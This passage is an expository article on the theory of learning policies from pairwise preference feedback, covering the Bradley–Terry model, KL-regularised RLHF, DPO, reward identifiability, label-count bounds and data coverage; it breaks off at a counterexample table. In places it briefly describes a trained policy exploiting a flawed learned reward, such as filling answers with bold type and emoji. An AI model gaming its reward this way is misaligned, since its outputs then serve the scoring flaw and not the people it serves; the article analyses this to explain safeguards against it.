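# When policies learned from limited preference feedback generalise

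## Learning a policy from comparisons, and what it means for it to generalise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another agent, on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers sample pairs of responses to a set of prompts, ask people to choose between them, fit a scoring function to the choices, and then adjust the model to produce responses that score well. This suits tasks where nobody can write down what a good answer is but most people recognise the better of two. Judgements cost money, so there are always few of them relative to the range of prompts the model will receive. The training split of Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset, holds 160,800 comparisons, but a deployed model also receives prompts that are not in the dataset. The theory of preference learning studies what must be true of the labelled data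 for the trained model to respond well to those prompts too.

Bradley and Terry published their statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Luce and Plackett later extended it to rankings of several items. In 2012 Yue and colleagues studied the dueling bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees a noisy label for which is better, and tries to keep its total losses as small as possible. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory of RLHF back to that work. Preference-based reinforcement learning applied the idea to agents that act over many steps, with people comparing whole trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions. A learner in the dueling bandit problem receives labels one at a time and can use them to choose the next pair, whereas a language model usually learns from one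 fixed batch.

### From labels to a reward model

In the standard set-up, a prompt $x$ comes from a fixed distribution, and a policy $\pi$, such as a language model, gives the probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ of each response $a$. Theorists mostly treat the whole response as a single action with nothing following it, a setting called a contextual bandit. A human sees the prompt with two responses, $a$ and $a'$, and returns a preference label, a single bit recording which is better.

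The Bradley–Terry model ties these bits to a hidden reward $r(x,a)$:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. This noise is useful because, under this formula, the frequency of disagreement reveals how far apart the rewards are, whereas a judge who always picked the better response would reveal only their order. Real annotators may well not follow the formula, though most theorems in the area assume that they do.

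We can infer nothing about some pairs from labels on others unless something connects them, usually a linear reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that $r(x,a) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers and the reward parameter $\theta^*$ is unknown. In practice, one gets $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pre-trained model and using the output of the remaining layers. The theory simplifies training by keeping these features fixed and fitting only the last layer, whereas in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 RLHF model, the features could also change while the reward model trained.

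Given $n$ labelled pairs, with $a_i^+$ the winner and $a_i^-$ the loser, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the parameter that minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(\langle \theta,\ \phi(x_i,a_i^+) - \phi(x_i,a_i^-)\rangle\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, and a computer can solve it efficiently because $L$ is convex. The formula uses only the differences between the features of two responses, and much of what follows depends on this.

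### The objective, its solution and the gap

A policy that simply chased the fitted reward would drift towards responses unlike anything the annotators saw, where the fit may be poor. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that fills its answers with bold type and emoji because the learned reward happens to like them. So RLHF penalises departure from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The KL-regularised objective is

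$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta>0$ is the strength of the penalty. (Notation varies: Zhao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$, and some papers set it to 1 by rescaling the reward.)

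The best policy has a closed form, and a few lines of algebra give it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set the derivation out in full. Fix one prompt, drop $x$ from the notation, and put both terms of the objective under one sum:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}.$$

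The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With this substitution, the objective for the prompt becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

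The same line yields the suboptimality gap, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one on the true objective. Averaging over prompts and subtracting,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state this as a lemma. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, proves the version for tasks with many steps, where the divergences add up over the situations that the trained policy itself reaches. The identity is exact and holds for any policy, however it was trained. It requires neither the Bradley–Terry model nor a linear reward.

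The order of the two policies inside the divergence matters. If the trained policy gives a response with probability 0.3 and the optimal policy gives it with probability 0.001, that response adds $0.3\log 300 \approx 1.7$ to the sum. If the two probabilities are swapped, the response's own term is close to zero, so how much the divergence rises when the trained policy neglects a good response depends on where it puts the probability instead. Some results use the other direction. For example, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove one of their lower bounds for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy. Zhu and colleagues use no penalty. They study the greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, and their gap is the expected reward lost, so the identity does not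 apply to it.

Solving the closed form for the reward gives $r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the $Z$ term cancels in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's log-ratios and fit the policy directly to the labels. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no separate reward model. For policies of the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle/\beta}$, the DPO loss is exactly the function $L(\theta)$ above. In the linear setting, the two-stage method (if it solves the second stage exactly) and DPO thus produce the same policy, and a theorem about one also applies to the other.

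### One prompt, two responses

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows that comparisons can leave part of the reward undetermined. It has one prompt and two responses, with features $\phi(a_0) = (1,1)$ and $\phi(a_1) = (1,0)$. With parameters $\theta = (\theta_1,\theta_2)$, the rewards are $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_1$. These differ by $\theta_2$, so a human prefers $a_0$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_2)$, whatever $\theta_1$ is. The optimal policy does not depend on $\theta_1$ either. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the optimal policy gives $a_0$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_2/\beta)$.

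Suppose the true parameter is $(5,1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Annotators then prefer $a_0$ about 73% of the time, and the optimal policy chooses it 88.1% of the time. If 70 of 100 labels favour $a_0$, maximum likelihood gives $\hat\theta_2 = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, while the true value is 1. The trained policy then chooses $a_0$ 84.5% of the time. By the identity, the suboptimality gap is $0.5 \times 0.0057$, or about 0.003. Every value of $\hat\theta_1$, however far from the true value of 5, fits the labels equally well and gives the same policy.

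Doubling the error in $\theta_2$ would more than quadruple the gap, to about 0.013. More generally, Han and colleagues show that, under their smoothness conditions, the gap near the optimum lies between two constant multiples of a quadratic function of the parameter error.

The free coordinate in this example is one case of a general ambiguity in the reward. Adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward preserves every difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the label probabilities do not change. The optimal policy does not change either, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ of the closed form and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards that differ only by such a function equivalent. Conversely, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, two rewards that give the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt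 have the same differences under that prompt, and so differ by a constant there. Even unlimited labels on every pair would therefore determine the reward only up to one constant per prompt.

This ambiguity does no harm in itself, but it means that scores of 6 on one prompt and 5 on another do not show which prompt got the better answer. Comparisons across prompts could link the constants, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such comparisons, but ordinary preference data do not contain them. The ambiguity can also make a harmless problem look hopeless. In the example, a bound that depends on how well the data cover the vector $(1,1)$ by itself diverges, because the only observed difference is $(0,1)$. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference vector from all the features. With $(1,0)$ as the reference vector, $(1,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$, which the data cover.

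Theorists often remove the ambiguity by convention. Zhu and colleagues require the coordinates of $\theta$ to sum to zero, and Han and colleagues confine the parameter to directions that some comparison can detect. The first convention is harmless when each response has its own coordinate, because raising all the coordinates equally then raises all the rewards equally and leaves the comparisons unchanged. With general features, it can restrict more than the overall level of the rewards. In the example, it sets $\theta_1 = -\theta_2$, which is one of many values that the labels allow.

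Whether that choice matters depends on the other prompts. Suppose we add a second prompt, with responses whose features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. Under the true parameter $(5,1)$, the first response is better by 5, and the optimal policy gives it almost always. But every label came from the first prompt and gives no information about $\theta_1$. If the fitting procedure returned $\hat\theta_1 = 0$, the trained policy would pick between the two responses at random, and the gap on this prompt would be about 2.15, hundreds of times the 0.003 on the prompt with the labels. Unlike an unknown constant per prompt, which never affects what any policy should do, a direction of $\theta$ that the training comparisons missed may have no effect on the training prompts and a large effect on new ones.

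### Prompts, labels and responses

A bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ means little until one knows what $n$ counts. It could count prompts that resemble those the model will receive, human labels, or sampled responses to each prompt. Developers can run short of any of these, but sampling another response takes some computation, while another label takes a person's time.

Han and colleagues distinguish between prompts, responses and labels. They assume responses are easy to obtain, generate several for each prompt, and choose which pairs to label when labels are limited. One of their experiments has more prompts than labels, starting from 1,000 prompts with two responses each and labelling 175 of them. Another has only 175 prompts but eight responses to each, and labels one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. In both experiments, choosing pairs by how informative they were, rather than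 arbitrarily, gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy.

Most of the theory merges at least two of the quantities. In the main analyses of Zhu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons, and each comparison uses a newly drawn prompt. The number of prompts therefore grows with the number of labels, so the bounds cannot separate the value of a new prompt from that of a second label on an old one. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent act without asking for human feedback each time, and try to keep the number of queries low.

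In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) measure sample size only by the number of training prompts, $n$. Their learner has access to the true reward of every response, so there are no preference labels and no labelling noise. Their training objective also averages exactly over all the responses a policy might give, whereas a real training run would use a sample. Zhu and colleagues' $n$ measures something different, so bounds of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the two papers are not competing answers to the same question. Zhu and colleagues' bound matters more to a developer with plenty of prompts and few annotators, while Li, Yi and colleagues' bound matters more to one with a reliable automatic grader.

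### Recovering the reward, predicting comparisons, acting well

A theorem can guarantee recovery of the reward parameter itself. An estimator is consistent if its error, $\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|$, goes to zero as the data grow without limit. In the two-response example, no estimator can be consistent for the whole of $\theta^*$, because the data do not depend on $\theta_1$. Han and colleagues describe a realistic version of this problem, in which the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates and some directions stay unlearnable however many comparisons one collects. They assume that such cases do not occur and that a single parameter minimises the expected loss. The error bounds of Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting each direction by how much the compared responses differed along it. In the example, this weighted error is just $|\hat\theta_2-\theta_2^*|$, which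 does go to zero.

A more modest aim is to predict new comparisons. If the new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, this is a standard supervised learning problem, and a reward model can do well at it without having learned anything about directions along which such pairs seldom differ.

Developers ultimately want a policy that acts well on new prompts. In this literature, that means a small suboptimality gap $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, averaged over fresh prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. The definition doesn't cover kinds of prompts that the distribution never produces. Li and colleagues use "generalisation error" for a different quantity, the difference between a policy's average performance on its training prompts and on the whole distribution. Given enough prompts, the reference policy with no further training has a tiny generalisation error because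 it performs about equally well on both. Its suboptimality gap may still be large, so a useful guarantee has to bound that gap.

Recovering $\theta^*$ is enough for the other two aims, but neither of them requires it. Predicting well on average does not ensure acting well, because training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, and the annotators may have compared few of those. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many labels are collected, even though the weighted error of the estimate shrinks to zero. A policy can also act well without accurate predictions everywhere. If it hardly ever gives either of two bad responses, it loses almost nothing by having them in the wrong order.

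Kim and colleagues point out that learning the optimal policy is equivalent to learning the preferences if every comparison probability is known exactly. With limited data, predicting preferences and choosing actions are distinct problems, and Li and colleagues base their argument on this distinction. They object that earlier analyses draw conclusions about the policy only after establishing that the reward estimate is consistent, which places stronger requirements on the data than learning the policy may need.

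## The view that the reward must be estimated accurately

The reward parameter $\theta^*$ is the most reusable thing a developer could learn from comparisons. A developer who knew it exactly could evaluate a policy by sampling its responses, computing their features and taking inner products with $\theta^*$. This would work for policies created after the annotators finished, and on prompts no annotator has seen, provided the linear formula still holds there. The developer could also change the penalty $\beta$, the reference policy or the mix of prompts without buying another label.

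A good estimate is almost as useful. Suppose $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\le\varepsilon$ and no feature vector is longer than $L$. The average features of two policies then differ by a vector of length at most $2L$. Since the divergence penalty does not depend on the reward, replacing $\theta^*$ with $\hat\theta$ changes the difference between the two policies' objectives by at most $2L\varepsilon$. The policy that is best under $\hat\theta$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat\theta$, so its true suboptimality gap is at most $2L\varepsilon$, whatever prompts it is given. The next question is how many labels are needed to make $\varepsilon$ small.

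### The error bound

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate, assuming that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ for the feature covariance of the labelled pairs. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}.$$

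Here $B$ is a known limit on the length of $\theta^*$, so every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, and $C$ is an unspecified constant.

The norm on the left is defined by $\|v\|_\Sigma^2=v^\top\Sigma v=\frac1n\sum_i\langle v,z_i\rangle^2$. With $v=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, this is the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences over the training pairs. The bound therefore limits the error only on the kinds of pairs annotators saw, which is why the greedy policy in the four-response example could keep failing while the weighted error went to zero.

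The squared error is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of unknowns and $n$ is the number of labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that a lower-bound argument rules out a better rate in general. The confidence level has little effect, since requiring 99% certainty adds only 4.6 to $d$.

The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at $LB$, and it reflects how little a label reveals when one response is much better than the other. When two responses have equal rewards, raising the reward difference by 0.1 changes the probability that the better one wins by 2.5 percentage points. At a difference of 5, the better response already wins 99.3% of the time, and the same increase adds only about 0.06 points. For large $LB$, $\gamma$ is close to $e^{-LB}$, so each extra unit of reward range multiplies the required number of labels by about $e^2\approx7.4$.

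With $d=1000$, a reward bound of $LB=5$, 99% certainty and $C=1$, $\gamma\approx0.0066$, and the bound requires 22.7 million labels to bring the root-mean-square error down to 1, or 2.3 billion to bring it down to 0.1. (If the true rewards were visible, 1,000 responses with linearly independent features would determine $\theta^*$ exactly.) With the 160,800 comparisons in the Anthropic-HH training split, the bound on the error is 11.9. But rewards between $-5$ and $5$ differ by at most 10, so the estimate $\hat\theta=0$, which requires no labels, has an error of at most 10, and the guarantee is uninformative for a dataset of this size.

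Part of this pessimism comes from the proof, which treats every pair as if it were at the flattest point of the curve. If the reward bound were 1 instead of 5, 26,000 labels would be enough for a root-mean-square error of 1. Zhu and colleagues also derive the distribution of the error in large samples, which uses each pair's own slope. It shows that a dataset with many close calls can be far more informative than the bound implies. On the other hand, two rewards between $-5$ and $5$ can differ by 10, and the version of the bound for rankings of several responses has $e^{2LB}$ in place of $e^{LB}$. With that factor, the 22.7 million becomes about 490 billion.

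The role of the slope suggests choosing near-ties to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds a method on this idea and reports more accurate reward models than earlier methods, on both real and synthetic data. However, such methods can fail with real annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways of actively choosing which trajectories to label. With crowd-sourced labels, none of them beat random choice, and no method predicted preferences well. The paper attributes this to different annotators wanting different things, which a single reward function cannot express.

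### From reward differences to the parameter

The argument for accurate estimation needs the ordinary error $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$, and the bound gives the weighted one. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ connects them, because $v^\top\Sigma v\ge\lambda_{\min}\|v\|^2$ for every $v$ and therefore

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\ \le\ \frac{\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}.$$

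If $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, the data cannot limit the error along some direction, as with $\theta_1$ in the two-response example. The full-rank condition requires $\lambda_{\min}$ to be above zero. It always fails when there are fewer labels than features, because $n$ vectors span at most $n$ dimensions. Zhu and colleagues handle the singular case by adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ and a term $\lambda B^2$ under the square root. With their recommended value of $\lambda$, the bound on the error along an unseen direction is a constant times $B$, which adds little to the assumption that $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$.

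Even when $\Sigma$ has full rank, reducing the ordinary error can take far more labels than reducing the weighted error. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to the mean squared length of the $z_i$, which is at most $4L^2$, so the smallest is at most $4L^2/d$. With $L=1$ and $d=1000$, this limit is 0.004, and only pairs that differ equally in every direction attain it. Bringing the ordinary error down to 1 then takes at least 250 times as many labels as doing the same for the weighted error, or at least 5.7 billion in the example above. An ordinary error of 1 guarantees only that the suboptimality gap is below 2.

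Language-model features are also far from evenly spread. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, which would put $\lambda_{\min}$ close to zero. A defender of the view can fairly reply that directions no sensible text uses are harmless, because new prompts will not use them either. But the requirement is then that the comparisons cover whatever directions matter on new prompts, which we cannot judge from $\Sigma$ alone.

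### Comparisons as a graph

The full-rank condition is easiest to picture for one prompt with a fixed list of responses, each with its own coordinate and reward. The responses are the points of a graph, with a line between any two that annotators compared. Then $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average of $(v_i-v_j)^2$ over the comparisons, which is zero only if $v$ is constant on each connected part of the graph. If the whole graph is connected, the only errors the data cannot reveal are equal shifts of all the rewards, which are harmless and which the sum-to-zero convention removes. If annotators compared A with B and C with D but nothing else, no number of labels would show whether A is better than C. Comparing B with C as well would fix this, because reward differences add up along a path.

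Their errors add up too, so the shape of the graph matters. The Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, measures how well connected the graph is, and the estimation error falls as it rises. (Here $\Sigma$ is that Laplacian, with each line weighted by its share of the comparisons.) For 16 responses, the value is 0.133 if annotators spread their comparisons evenly over all 120 pairs, 0.067 if they compare every other response with one common response, and 0.0026 if they compare each response only with the next in a chain. By the bound, the chain needs 52 times as many labels as the even spread, while comparing everything with one common response needs only twice as many.

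This is a serious problem for language models, because without comparisons across prompts, the data doesn't link responses to different prompts, and a new prompt has no comparisons at all. Generalising to new prompts therefore depends on the reward being close to linear in the shared features. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model ranked 66% of Anthropic-HH test pairs correctly, against 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. This is some evidence for linearity, but it is limited because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

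### When few features matter

Structure in $\theta^*$ can reduce the number of labels needed. Someone choosing a phone, for example, may care only about the price and the camera. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $\theta^*$ are non-zero, at unknown positions. The best achievable rate for the squared weighted error then improves from $d/n$ to $(k/n)\log(d/k)$.

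The estimator that attains this rate has to try every set of $k$ features, which is hopeless at any realistic size. For $d=4096$ and $k=50$ there are about $10^{116}$ such sets. The practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the logistic loss, which sets many entries exactly to zero and keeps the problem convex. Its guarantee depends on the data. With no condition on $\Sigma$ (which Yao and colleagues call the Gram matrix), the squared error is of order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$. It improves to $(k/n)\log d$ if

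$$\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{whenever}\quad\sum_{j\notin S}|\theta_j|\ \le\ 3\sum_{j\in S}|\theta_j|$$

for some set $S$ of at most $k$ features. In words, the compared responses must differ noticeably along every direction that is concentrated on a few features. Directions spread thinly over thousands of features may go unseen, so the condition can hold with fewer labels than features. Under it, the ordinary parameter error shrinks at the same rate, and the estimate does recover $\theta^*$.

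Ignoring constants, with $d=4096$, $k=50$ and a target squared error of 0.1, the general rate requires about 41,000 labels. The exhaustive search needs 2,200, nearly 19 times fewer, and the penalised estimator needs 4,200 if the condition on $\Sigma$ holds. Without the condition, the penalised estimator needs 41,600, so its guarantee is no improvement on the general rate.

That condition is demanding because it covers vectors with a single non-zero entry, so the mean squared difference between compared responses must be at least ½ on every feature. Over 4,096 features, these sum to at least 2,048, so some compared feature vectors must be at least 45 apart. Yao and colleagues treat the largest such distance as a constant, and their bounds contain the same kind of factor $1/\gamma^2$, which grows exponentially with that distance. The constant in the fast rate therefore stays fixed as $d$ grows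 only if the parameter shrinks or the labels become noisier to match.

Their experiments are still encouraging. On synthetic data with $d=100$, the penalty helped most when the true parameter was very sparse or there were few labels. They then trained a linear layer on the frozen 2,048-dimensional features of Llama-3.2-1B, using the rm-static and SHP preference datasets, and the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. When they fine-tuned whole models, the gain fell to 0.9%.

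These results do not establish that human preferences are sparse in such features. On rm-static, the fitted model used 4.5% of the features (about 92) with 800 labels and 7.5% (about 154) with 3,200, so the number of features had not levelled off at a fixed $k$. The penalty also shrank as $n$ grew, which allows more features regardless of how many non-zero entries $\theta^*$ has. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the feature space leaves a linear reward linear but generally makes every entry of $\theta^*$ non-zero, and nobody designed the last layer of a language model so that each coordinate would represent one human concern.

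### Getting the order right

A large reward range makes $\gamma$ tiny, yet it ought to make the task easier. When one response is better by 5, the labels provide very little information about whether the difference is 5 or 6, but they make it almost certain which response is better. A bound on the size of the error doesn't account for this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) requires only that the learned reward put pairs in the right order.

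Their argument starts from the margin of a pair, the true difference between its two rewards. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the estimate has the right sign. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the mean squared error in the estimated differences is 0.05. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of pairs have an error of 1 or more, so the reward model orders at least 85% of pairs correctly. In general, for any threshold $t$,

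$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ P(\text{margin}\ge t)-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{t^2}.$$

The mean squared error here is over test pairs, but training controls it only on training pairs. Connectivity relates the two errors. For any two candidate reward functions, we can compute the ratio of their mean squared disagreement on the training pairs to that on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio, and the bound on the test error is inversely proportional to it. When connectivity is low, two reward functions can be nearly indistinguishable on the training data and still disagree on the test pairs.

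For one prompt with separate rewards, connectivity is the Fiedler value times the number of responses. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_Q$ is the feature covariance of the test pairs. This makes the defender's reply precise, since a direction needs coverage only in proportion to how much the test pairs vary along it. The definition also applies to neural networks, which have no single $\Sigma$.

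The theorem still depends on the reward scale. Its error term contains a constant that is 0.000045 for scores between $-5$ and $5$. This constant shrinks exponentially as the range grows, while the benefit of a wider margin grows only with the margin's square. A synthetic experiment with 16 items gives better evidence that margins help. Pukdee and colleagues kept the order and range of the rewards but spaced them evenly, which widened the narrowest margins. Accuracy rose substantially when there were few comparisons, and the advantage faded as more were added. In another experiment, they changed how they sampled the losing responses. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

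They also tried the two quantities on real data. They trained linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy (%) |
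|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

Neither margins nor connectivity alone explains how the datasets ranked. SHP has the narrowest margins, yet it beat Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have low connectivity and contain many safety comparisons that cover UltraFeedback's range of tasks poorly. SHP also has the highest connectivity, but it lost to UltraFeedback, which has wider margins. Both factors matter because, in the accuracy bound, an error does harm only if it exceeds the margin. Errors can therefore still do harm on pairs that are nearly tied, even with good coverage, and on pairs the training data give no information about, even with wide margins.

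Four datasets are weak evidence for a two-factor account. Anthropic-HH had a slightly wider margin than PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly four times its connectivity, but scored no better. The margins are calculated from the learned rewards, so they are available only after training. The absolute connectivity values are also hard to interpret. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but it was 0.0009 between UltraFeedback's training pairs and its own test pairs. Sampling error is a likely cause, since 10,000 pairs give a poor estimate of the smallest eigenvalue in thousands of dimensions.

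A developer can influence both quantities by changing how responses are sampled. In a second paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar study a common recipe that draws $N$ responses, picks the best and pairs it with one of the others. Raising $N$ widens the margins of the fitted reward roughly in proportion to $N$, but it lowers connectivity by concentrating the comparisons on the top responses. They advise using a large $N$ when labels are scarce. This is compatible with asking about near-ties, because the recipe changes the reward being fitted, whereas near-ties help to measure a fixed one.

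On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$, but required generating twice as many responses. Finding the best of 16 responses by knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise judgements, so picking 2,048 winners would take 30,720 judgements, far more than the 8,192 needed with $N=2$. (The paper counts $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four, which is the number of rounds.) The larger $N$ therefore saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

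### Reward models trained on few labels

Developers train reward models on far fewer labels than these theorems require. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start from 1,000 labelled pairs. They train a small network to compress the language model's embeddings and reconstruct them. They then perturb the compressed versions and treat the results as additional labelled pairs. They prove that this lowers the estimation error if the original sample is large enough and the reconstruction improves fast enough as that sample grows. The synthetic pairs contain no new human judgement, so they help to the extent that people would prefer small variations of a winning response to small variations of a losing one.

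Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, go further and use a poor reward model to label training data. They fit a linear classifier to a language model's internal activations using 500 labelled pairs, label 50,000 more pairs with it, and train the language model on those labels with DPO or a similar method. The activations have more than 1,000 dimensions, so 500 pairs are far too few to determine the classifier's parameter. On Anthropic-HH, the classifier agreed with the human label only 57–62% of the time.

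Galatolo and Beloucif call this close to the ceiling because two annotators agree on about 63% of pairs. The true ceiling may be higher. If each annotator picks the more popular response 75.5% of the time, two of them agree 63% of the time, but a model that always predicted the more popular response would match 75.5% of labels.

Even so, the classifier's labels were useful. Galatolo and Beloucif used DPO on Anthropic-HH to compare policies trained on these labels with policies trained directly on the same 500 human labels. In a judge model's comparisons, the classifier-based policy won clearly for two of five language models (by 47% to 29% for the largest, with the rest ties). Results were close for two more, and the classifier-based policy did slightly worse for the smallest. Direct training overtook the method once it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. A rough reward estimate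 can therefore improve a policy long before the parameter is known, but a modest number of extra human labels helped more than 50,000 labels from the rough estimate.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much additional labels help. In its theoretical model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number, the achievable gain in true reward grows only like $\sqrt{\log M}$. By this law, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the gain by about 1.4.

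If the reward is linear, a label on one response carries information about others, which violates the independence assumption, and knowing $\theta^*$ would allow gains well beyond this limit. But Aouad and colleagues also trained neural reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and used them to select responses to 128 new prompts. These models could generalise across responses, yet the gains still followed the slow curve. For the smallest model trained on noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the best gain achieved, too close to separate, while $\sqrt M$ explained only 80%.

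## The view that data need only cover the policies worth deploying

Estimating rewards accurately for all responses requires labels on some that no good policy would ever give. If a model never answers in capital letters, it doesn't matter whether the reward model scores capitals at −3 or −8, but a score of +8 matters a great deal because training will then push the model towards using them. Zhu and colleagues build their theory of policy learning on this asymmetry. It requires comparisons that cover the responses of one good policy, and a training method that avoids responses whose high scores rest on little evidence.

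### One unlucky label

Their counterexample has one prompt, four responses and the true parameter $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1)$. (They add a third feature, zero for every response, so that the coordinates of $\theta^*$ can sum to zero.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
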